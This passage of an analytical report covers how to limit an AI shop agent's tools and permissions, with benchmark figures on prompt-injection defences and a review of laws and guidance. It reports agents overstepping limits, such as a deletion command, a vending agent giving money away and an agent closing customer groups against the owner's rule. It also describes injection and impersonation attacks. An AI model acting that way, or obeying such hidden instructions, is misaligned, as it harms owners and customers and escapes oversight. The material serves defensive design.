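Cuts under the weekly limit also compound, but more slowly. If an agent made the largest allowed cut each week, the price would fall from 6.50 to 5.20, then 4.16, then 3.33. The floor would block the next full cut, to 2.66. The weekly limit gives the owner time to notice that the price is falling, and the floor limits how far it can fall even if the owner doesn't notice.

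If a product's cost is blank, the price change is refused, because treating the cost as zero would remove the price floor. The cost must come from a record the agent can't edit, or the agent could lower the floor and then the price. Each approval from the owner covers one product at one price, so approval for a clearance sale at 2.50 doesn't authorise the agent to give the product away.

This code controls only the listed price. Claudius also gave money away through discount codes, and the shop agent could do so through refunds, which need their own cap. If the agent gets a discount tool, the server should compare the cost with what the customer pays after the discount.

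### A limit on turning customers away

A rate limit alone fails here too. An agent that may close one group a day can shut out 38 of the 40 groups in 38 days. The access tool needs a minimum share of customers who can still buy:

```
close_group(group):
    lock the access settings
    if group is not one of the named groups:
        refuse
    after = the current settings, with group closed
    total = customers on the owner's reference list
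    served = customers on that list who could still buy under after
    if served < 0.875 × total:
        refuse
    if the owner has not approved closing this group:
        ask the owner, stop
    use up the approval
    save after, record the call
```

If the 40 groups were equal in size, 87.5% of customers would be 35 groups, the minimum the designers chose earlier. Counting customers is safer because real groups vary in size. If the five largest groups held 6,000 of the 10,000 customers, a 35-group minimum would let the agent exclude 60% of customers. A percentage limit also stays equally strict when the shop adds groups.

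The reference list has to stay fixed until the owner changes it. If the server instead counted only people who had bought something in the past month, customers the agent had shut out would drop off the list, and the agent could shut out another 12.5% of the rest each month. After ten months, about 26% (0.875^10) of the original customers would remain, even though every closure was within the limit.

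Without the lock, if two closures arrived at the same moment while 36 groups were open, each might pass the check because it alone would leave 35 open, but together they would leave 34. Even with the lock, the agent could propose closing a different five groups each day, so that every customer was shut out one day in eight. The owner's approval might catch that, or a second limit could cap how many days each group may be closed.

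### Masks and shields in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement-learning researchers were separating the choice of an action from permission to take it before language models had tools. The Atari programs had one output for each valid action. When an action is valid only some of the time, designers can use an action mask. The program gives each action i a score zᵢ, and the mask mᵢ is 1 if the action is permitted and 0 if it isn't. The chance of choosing the action is then:

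P(i) = mᵢ e^(zᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ mⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Suppose a pricing program gives prices of 0.00, 5.00 and 6.50 scores of 2, 1 and 1. Without a mask, it chooses 0.00 about 58% of the time. Masking 0.00 reduces that to zero, and the program then chooses each of the other two prices half the time.

A shield is a separate program between the learner and its environment. It uses a model of how the environment responds to work out which actions keep the system safe, and it blocks or replaces the rest. Because it predicts later effects, it can block an action that does no immediate harm. In the shop, it might block a large order that would leave too little stock for orders the shop had already accepted. Like a mask, a shield needs someone to say what is forbidden, but it also needs an accurate model of the environment, which is hard to build for a shop full of people.

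### Hiding tools until the agent needs them

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* describes risk-aware causal gating, a method that resembles a mask over tools. Each tool has a contract that lists its description, preconditions (the facts it requires), effects (the facts it produces), cost, risk level and required authorisation. For example, the tool that closes a customer group might require a group number, produce the fact "group closed", carry a high risk and need the fact "owner approved".

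At each step, the software works out which tools to show:

1. It finds the cheapest chain of tools from the current facts to the goal, where the score of a chain is the sum of the tools' costs plus λ times their risk penalties. The penalties are 0 for low risk, 1 for medium and 4 for high.
2. It takes the next tools on that chain whose preconditions hold.
3. It removes any medium- or high-risk tool that lacks authorisation.
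4. If nothing is left, it shows a tool that can obtain the missing authorisation, such as one that asks the user to confirm. If no such tool exists, it stops and asks for help.

The setting λ determines how strongly the software avoids risk. At λ = 2, it takes a longer, safer chain over a short, risky one. At λ = 0.5, it chose risky shortcuts, got stuck because they were unauthorised, and failed half the tasks that needed authorisation.

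The test had 182 tasks and about 100 tools. The main experiment used a simple program that followed every hostile instruction whose tool was visible to it. With all the tools visible, an average of 26 at each step were risky, and every attack succeeded. With gating at λ = 2, the average fell to 0.18 and no attack succeeded. Seven language models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-OSS 120B, also made no risky calls under attack. An older filter that ignored risk let risky calls through in 25% of trials.

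The same researchers wrote the method, the tasks, the risk labels and the attacks, and the 25% matches the share of tasks they built with a risky shortcut. Gating also fails if hostile text can create an authorisation. When the researchers let attacks forge one, 25% of the attacks again succeeded.

The method also does not check the arguments of tool calls. In one of the test's tasks, the agent may send an email once it has read the message it is answering, because reading counts as confirming the recipient. The email tool therefore becomes available just after the agent has read text that an attacker could have written, and the gate does not stop the agent from sending the email to a different address.

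### Do fewer tools make an agent less useful?

We can't tell this from the gating test, because agents completed every task both with all the tools and with gating at λ = 2. AgentDojo, a public set of 97 tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, is more informative. Its attacks hide instructions in the data the agent reads. One of its standard defences, the tool filter, has a model choose the tools a task needs and removes the others before the agent starts.

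Doron Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, re-scored the published AgentDojo runs of an early version of GPT-4o on 76 of the tasks. The tool filter reduced successful attacks from 45.7% to 6.5%. When there were no attacks, the agent completed 69.7% of tasks with the filter and 67.1% without it, a difference small enough to be chance. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, however, found that the same filter reduced usefulness because it either removes a tool completely or allows every use of it.

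The outcome depends on how accurately the filter predicts which tools a task needs. Doron Shavit's own system has a model list the tools and some of the arguments a request should need, then checks each call against that plan. The plans allowed about four tools out of 11 to 28, and 16.2% of legitimate tasks needed a tool that the plan had left out. Letting the agent always use tools that only read the user's own data reduced this to 8.8%, with no increase in harmful actions, because calls that send or change something still had to pass the check. These figures come from replaying old runs, and a live agent might have found other ways to finish some blocked tasks or to do harm.

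Hiding tools would achieve little for the shop agent, which has only four narrow tools. It matters much more when a deployer has connected several public servers and the agent can see 36 tools.

### Rules about arguments

Progent checks what a call contains as well as which tool it uses. A policy might allow a Slack message only if the recipient is "alice", and Progent refuses any call that no rule allows. A model writes the first policy from the user's request, then proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, similar in purpose to AWS's Zelkova, checks whether each change would add permissions. Changes that would do so need approval, while those that only narrow permissions take effect at once.

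Only 6% of policy changes on AgentDojo were expansions, so the system would ask for approval far less often than one that asks about every call. In the main experiment, software approved every expansion, and the attack success rate still fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, it fell to zero. That reviewer was looking for inappropriate rules, and an ordinary owner might miss some.

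A policy based on the user's request can fail when the request is vague. Yu, Kim and Choi ran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using Gemma 4 26B for both the agent and the policies, and traced nine of the 16 remaining failures to one request to pay a bill "like last month". It didn't name an account, so the policy couldn't exclude the attacker's. NOMOS instead used a fixed rule that the agent may pay only people whom the user named or had paid before. The rule stopped every payment to the attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate bill whose account number appeared only in the bill. In 8 of 288 attacks, the agent sent money to someone the user had paid before, which the rule allows.

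*aiAuthZ* (2026) reports the same kind of drawback. An allowlist of known payees reduced completed banking tasks from 100% to 80% because it blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee. Similarly, if a shop let its agent refund only customers who had received a refund before, the agent would be just as safe but much less useful, because it could not issue a customer's first refund.

*AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) combines a check with a temporary credential. If the check allows a call, the software issues a signed token for that action. In the paper's banking policy, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The recipient must appear in text the designers trust, such as the user's request. A stolen or misused token can therefore do much less harm than a key that works all day.

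AgentCap also reduces an agent's trust score by 30% after each refused or abnormal call. From a starting score of 0.80, three such calls in a row lower it to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. The agent loses its power to change things after the second call and all its permissions after the third. This would stop a shop agent from trying below-cost prices fifty times a day. But an agent setting sensible prices could also lose its permissions if a blank cost field made the server refuse several of them.

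### The measured cost

| System and test | Successful attacks, without and with it | Tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Causal gating, own test, obedient program | 100% to 0% | 100% to 100% |
| Tool filter, 76 AgentDojo tasks, GPT-4o | 45.7% to 6.5% | 67.1% to 69.7% |
| Progent, AgentDojo, GPT-4o, tested by Shi and colleagues | 39.9% to 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent, AgentDojo banking, Gemma 4 26B, tested by Yu, Kim and Choi | 46.5% to 5.6% | 79.2% to 62.5% |
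| NOMOS, AgentDojo banking, Gemma 4 26B | 46.5% to 0% | 79.2% to 70.8% |
| AgentCap, AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% to 5.1% | Down 3.1 points |
| AgentCap, AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% to 0% | Down 7.2 points |

The rows don't form a ranking, because the models, tasks and policies differ and most of the results come from the people who built the system. These factors can matter a lot, as the two Progent rows show. Progent's developers found little loss of usefulness with GPT-4o, while a rival team found a loss of 16.7 points with a smaller model on only 16 banking tasks.

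The banking losses are small compared with one Slack result for NOMOS. One of its rules checked an argument that the tool didn't have, so the rule never blocked anything, and 15 of 105 attacks got through. After the software replaced it with a broader rule, no attacks got through, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. Many Slack tasks require the agent to act on names it has just read in a message, and the broader rule treats those names as untrusted.

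Checking the limits adds very little computing time. Every AgentCap check took less than a fifth of a millisecond. The main drawbacks are the blocked work and the effort of writing good rules.

### When the rules are wrong

A program enforces a faulty rule as strictly as a sound one. When Yu, Kim and Choi had a model turn the airline's policy into rules, 37% of the 79 candidate rules had structural faults. One airline rule required the customer's approval just to look up a flight. A retail rule blocked all tools until the customer had logged in, including the tools for logging in. Their software finds such faults by comparing each rule with the tool definitions.

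Some rules look sound but have the wrong meaning. A telecom policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. The researchers caught the error by replaying the rule over recorded work, where it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. The shop's designers could replay their new check over the owner's past price changes to find out before launch if it would have refused, for example, half of the clearance sales.

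*AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) automates the repair of such rules. It starts with expert-written rules and a set of recorded runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It finds the runs that the rules misclassify and searches for the simplest properties that distinguish the missed dangers from the false alarms. It then adds a condition, an exception or a new branch to a rule, or removes a condition, and keeps the change only if the score improves. For example, a rule against deleting files might gain an exception for temporary ones.

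They used 191 runs of agents executing code and 100 runs of simulated household robots:

| Rules | Code: false alarms | Code: missed dangers | Robots: false alarms | Robots: missed dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 31 | 1 | 0 | 35 |
| After learning | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

Ma and colleagues report that the learned rules had F1 scores of 0.98 for code and 0.93 for robots. F1 combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of dangers caught, and a perfect score is 1. The robot score is probably too high, because the test included all 52 unsafe robot runs in the dataset, which would leave none to learn from unless the training and test runs overlapped. In another experiment with a 70/30 split, the scores on new runs were 0.96 for code and 0.84 for robots.

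AutoSpec's results don't include how many tasks agents completed under the learned rules, so we don't know how much the rules reduce the agents' usefulness. Ma and colleagues suggest using the approvals and refusals that people give in daily work as labels, but these could be unreliable because people approve many actions they should refuse. A shop owner who approved below-cost prices could teach the software to permit them.

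### What the benchmarks leave out

AgentDojo assumes an honest user and an attack hidden in the data, but in the shop the user may be the attacker, trying to get a free PlayStation. Systems that derive permissions from the request offer little protection against this. When Doron Shavit simulated a different person taking over a session, the plan-based check detected the change no better than chance, because each new request came with its own matching plan. The owner therefore has to set the shop's limits, as with the cost floor.

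The tests are also short. AgentDojo runs typically contain three to five calls, and AutoSpec's code runs averaged 1.4 recorded events. Such tests would never show a product losing 90% of its price over 22 cuts, or a shop closing to one group a day. Even in short runs, designers miss combinations of actions. *Bounded Agents* simulated a model completely under an attacker's control, and 18 attacks on AgentDojo succeeded despite the paper's checks, four of them because nobody had written a rule against that pair of actions.

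Attacks that need only words fall outside Progent, AgentCap and NOMOS, which check tool calls. The shop agent's false promises raise the same problem.

It is also unclear how much these defences add for current models. GPT-5.2 followed none of the hidden instructions in Doron Shavit's 20 live trials, and the two 2026 models in *aiAuthZ* each resisted every attack in 20 trials. But a third of the attacks in AgentCap's much larger set succeeded against GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off. Twenty trials without a successful attack are also compatible with a true success rate of up to 14%. Even if a model already resists an attack, a check against that attack can block legitimate work, as the known-payee list did.

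These tests wouldn't show whether the price floor is worth having, because an agent can set a price of zero without being attacked. The designers can measure how much ordinary work the limits block by giving the agent the same everyday tasks on a test copy of the shop, with and without the limits, and counting the sales, refunds and replies that no longer go through.

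## Do laws and standards require this before launch, and is it done?

None of the main laws and standards on AI agents requires designers to list everything an agent can do. Several recommend parts of that work, and the European Union's AI Act will require some of it for high-risk systems from December 2027. The invented shop's agent would probably not count as high-risk. There is little independent data on how many deployers do the work anyway.

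Documenting an agent's tools, analysing the harm it could foreseeably do, and restricting its permissions are separate demands that are easy to confuse. The shop's owner could document all four tools without noticing that a price can be zero. The owner could also analyse the harm from a zero price and change nothing, or replace the price key with a narrower one without checking what the agent can still do.

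### Singapore's advice to deployers

IMDA's framework covers all three. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched it in January 2026, according to her ministry's announcement (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. It is non-binding best-practice guidance, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

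IMDA advises organisations to tell users what actions an agent can take and what data it can access, and to keep a central record of every agent's identity and permissions. It recommends weighing the likelihood and impact of each risk before deployment, and suggests taint tracing, which means mapping the agent's workflows to see where untrusted data could travel. It also recommends giving an agent only the tools and data its task needs, and enforcing those limits with access controls instead of instructions.

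After taking these steps, the organisation decides whether it can tolerate the remaining risk. IMDA accepts that nobody can anticipate every risk before launch, so it also recommends a gradual rollout with continuous monitoring.

### Would Singapore's framework catch a price of zero?

The shop's owner could apply IMDA's risk factors to the agent like this:

| Factor | What the owner would find | What the owner could still miss |
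|---|---|---|
| Scope of actions | The agent can change prices, access and refunds as well as read them | The price range starts at 0.00 |
| Reversibility | Prices are easy to change back, but completed sales aren't | Customers who were shut out may never return |
| Sensitive data | The agent handles names and addresses | The refund tool may return an address with each receipt |
| Exposure to outside systems | Any customer can send it text | A customer might pose as the owner |
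| Autonomy | It chooses its own price changes | Many small cuts can add up |

The owner would learn from the framework that the agent needs limits, but not where to set them. One of IMDA's sample controls is a strict input format for each tool, but a price of 0.00 would pass because it is correctly formatted. IMDA also advises deployers of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, to attempt disallowed actions before launch. That test would reveal a faulty price floor only if the owner had already decided to have one.

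The framework is more helpful with harms that a list of tools would not show. IMDA names unfair treatment of different groups as a type of risk, which should lead the owner to check who gets excluded. It also warns that pricing agents from different companies could settle on higher prices without being told to collude.

### What will the EU's AI Act require?

The AI Act is binding, but its risk-management duties apply only to high-risk systems. Those duties fall on the provider, roughly the party that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. If the shop's owner had built the agent for use in the shop, the owner would be both provider and deployer.

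*Article 9*, as published by the European Commission, requires the provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. The provider must also evaluate the risks under "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and any that emerge from monitoring after launch, and adopt measures to address the risks it has identified. It must test the system before launch and judge the remaining risk acceptable. Article 11 requires technical documentation, including a description of how the system interacts with other software.

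The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Forging a board resolution to get free goods would arguably count, since journalists have done this to a vending agent and published the story. Under Recital 65, in the Act's explanatory preamble, the instructions for use should cover foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks, so that the deployer knows about them. Neither the definition nor the recital requires the provider to list actions whose harm nobody could reasonably foresee.

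The shop agent would probably not be high-risk. The Act reserves that label mainly for safety parts of regulated products and for listed uses such as hiring, education, law enforcement and credit scoring. Setting the price of ordinary goods isn't on the list. But the agent would normally be high-risk in the EU if it also chose job candidates, as Luna did in San Francisco, or decided which customers were creditworthy enough to pay later.

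Even then, Article 9 would cover only the harms on the shop's map that affect health, safety or fundamental rights. The owner losing 300 a day because the agent gives a product away is not one of them. Turning away most customers could be if, for example, the agent excluded people along ethnic lines.

Other laws apply to the shop whatever its risk category. For example, EU rules on geo-blocking generally forbid shops from blocking customers from their websites because of their nationality or where they live. An agent that closed the shop to people in one EU country could break those rules with a single call. The rules forbid the result but do not give designers a method for finding such actions in advance.

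### Advice from security specialists

OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, has a name for the gap between what an agent needs and what it can do. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes a weakness that lets a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output lead to damaging actions, whatever made the model malfunction. It gives three root causes, which are easy to illustrate in the shop:

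- excessive functionality, such as a tool for deleting products that the agent never needs
- excessive permissions, such as a price key that can also delete products
- excessive autonomy, such as closing customer groups without the owner's approval

OWASP's separate list for agentic applications adds dangers such as tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, and failures that spread from one agent to another. Both lists are voluntary. They help designers recognise known kinds of weakness, but someone still has to find out what the price key allows.

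Six national cyber-security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published more detailed advice, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). They recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, limiting the agent to an approved list of tools and versions, and using STPA. They also warn that over-optimisation can drive agents to extreme or unsafe actions when nobody clearly enforces the boundaries. Setting a price of zero is an example of such an action.

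The agencies also describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. Its owner checks the permissions only at launch. Other agents gradually come to trust it, and an attacker who compromises one of its low-risk tools can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made every call. A list of tools wouldn't be enough to catch this risk, because the compromised tool looked harmless on its own.

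Their broadest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out much of what companies now do with them. The shop agent pays out refunds and handles customers' addresses, so an owner who followed this advice strictly might not launch it.

### New guidance from NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published several texts on agents since August 2026. Some use the term "super intelligence", which a September executive order requires federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence".

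Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises NIST's design tenets from October. Each agent should have its own identity and only minimal, temporary, revocable access. Its permissions should also stay separate from its decisions about what to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology can't fully meet every tenet.

Another October document, which NIST wrote with CISA and the National Security Agency, lists ten voluntary practices for handling incidents, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the practices include a structured risk assessment before any training run, evaluation or deployment. CISA and the NSA had already co-written the May guidance, although the article calls the October document the first government effort to advise designers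 and deployers on the risks of agents.

The document defines a control incident as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Actions that an attacker instructed don't count. The definition might cover the shop agent closing 38 customer groups on its own initiative, against the owner's rule, but probably not a customer tricking it into setting a price of zero. The shop's map has to include both kinds of action.

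NIST is also preparing versions of its main catalogue of security controls for AI, with versions planned for single agents and for several agents working together. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)*, lists a January 2026 discussion draft for predictive AI.

### Does any text require the full list?

| Text | Who must follow it | Document the tools | Analyse foreseeable harm | Restrict permissions |
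|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA's framework | Nobody | Partly, by telling users the range of actions | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | No, but Article 11 requires technical documentation | Yes | Only if it is a suitable way to reduce a risk |
| OWASP's entry | Nobody | No | It describes a weakness but sets no procedure | Yes |
| Six agencies' guidance | Nobody | Partly, through a register of outside components | Yes | Yes |
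| NIST's identity tenets | Nobody | No, but they call for a record of the agent's actions | No set procedure | Yes |
| US incident practices | Nobody | No | Yes, before each deployment | Yes |

The closest match is the "flight plan", an idea NIST discussed in August. The Japanese technology site @IT reports in *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* that a flight plan sets out the approved range of an agent's actions in advance. Software can then stop the agent if it leaves that range. But a flight plan lists only approved actions, so it leaves out the undesired actions that the agent's credentials may still allow.

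A law that required a complete list of an agent's possible actions would be hard to obey, because designers can't write one for an agent that runs code. A more practical rule would require them to list the range of every argument and the effective permissions of every credential.

### What companies report doing

IMDA's framework includes accounts from companies that have done parts of this work. The most relevant comes from Dayos, which sells business automation software and uses an agent to handle its own IT requests. Before launch, Dayos scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

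| Share of requests | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets | Act without an engineer, with a sample audited every two weeks |
| 30% | Diagnosing a failed connection | Propose a fix and wait for an engineer's approval |
| 10% | Security changes | Nothing |

This resembles the choices the shop's designers made for each action, but Dayos started from the requests it expected, not from what the agent's credentials allow. If the credential for resetting employees' passwords could also reset an administrator's, scoring "password reset" as a low-risk request wouldn't reveal that.

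Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, limits the effect of an agent's actions instead. Before its payroll agent starts each month, the human-resources director caps what it may transfer at the total base salary plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks anything above that cap.

Both companies described their own systems, and neither gave incident counts from before and after the change. Companies are also more likely to volunteer accounts that reflect well on them, so these examples show that the work is possible but don't show that it is common.

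### What independent data show

The 2025 AI Agent Index, published by academic researchers in February 2026, covers 30 prominent agents and is based on public information and correspondence with developers. The researchers found no disclosed results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information on testing by outsiders for 23.

These figures measure what developers disclose, and a developer may have tested an agent or mapped its actions without publishing anything. They also describe products rather than individual deployments, where the deployer often decides which tools and credentials an agent gets.

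There is even less independent data on deployers. Stein counted published tools and their downloads, but couldn't see what permissions people gave them. The 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions described how they handle an agent's requests after launch. No independent survey seems to have measured how many deployers compare an agent's effective permissions with its task before launch.

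There also seems to be no study that compares accident rates between deployers who map an agent's actions and those who don't. Individual accidents provide some indirect evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend replacing long-lived keys with credentials that expire when a job is complete. If PocketOS's token had expired after the company finished setting up its web domains, the agent's deletion command would have failed. That supports restricting permissions, but an expired token would have blocked the deletion even if nobody had listed the agent's possible actions.

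A comparison between companies would be hard to interpret, because those that map their agents carefully may also keep better backups and train their staff better, so they might have fewer serious accidents even if the mapping didn't help. A fairer test would give similar deployers the same agent, ask half of them to map its actions before launch, and count how many dangerous permissions each group left in place.
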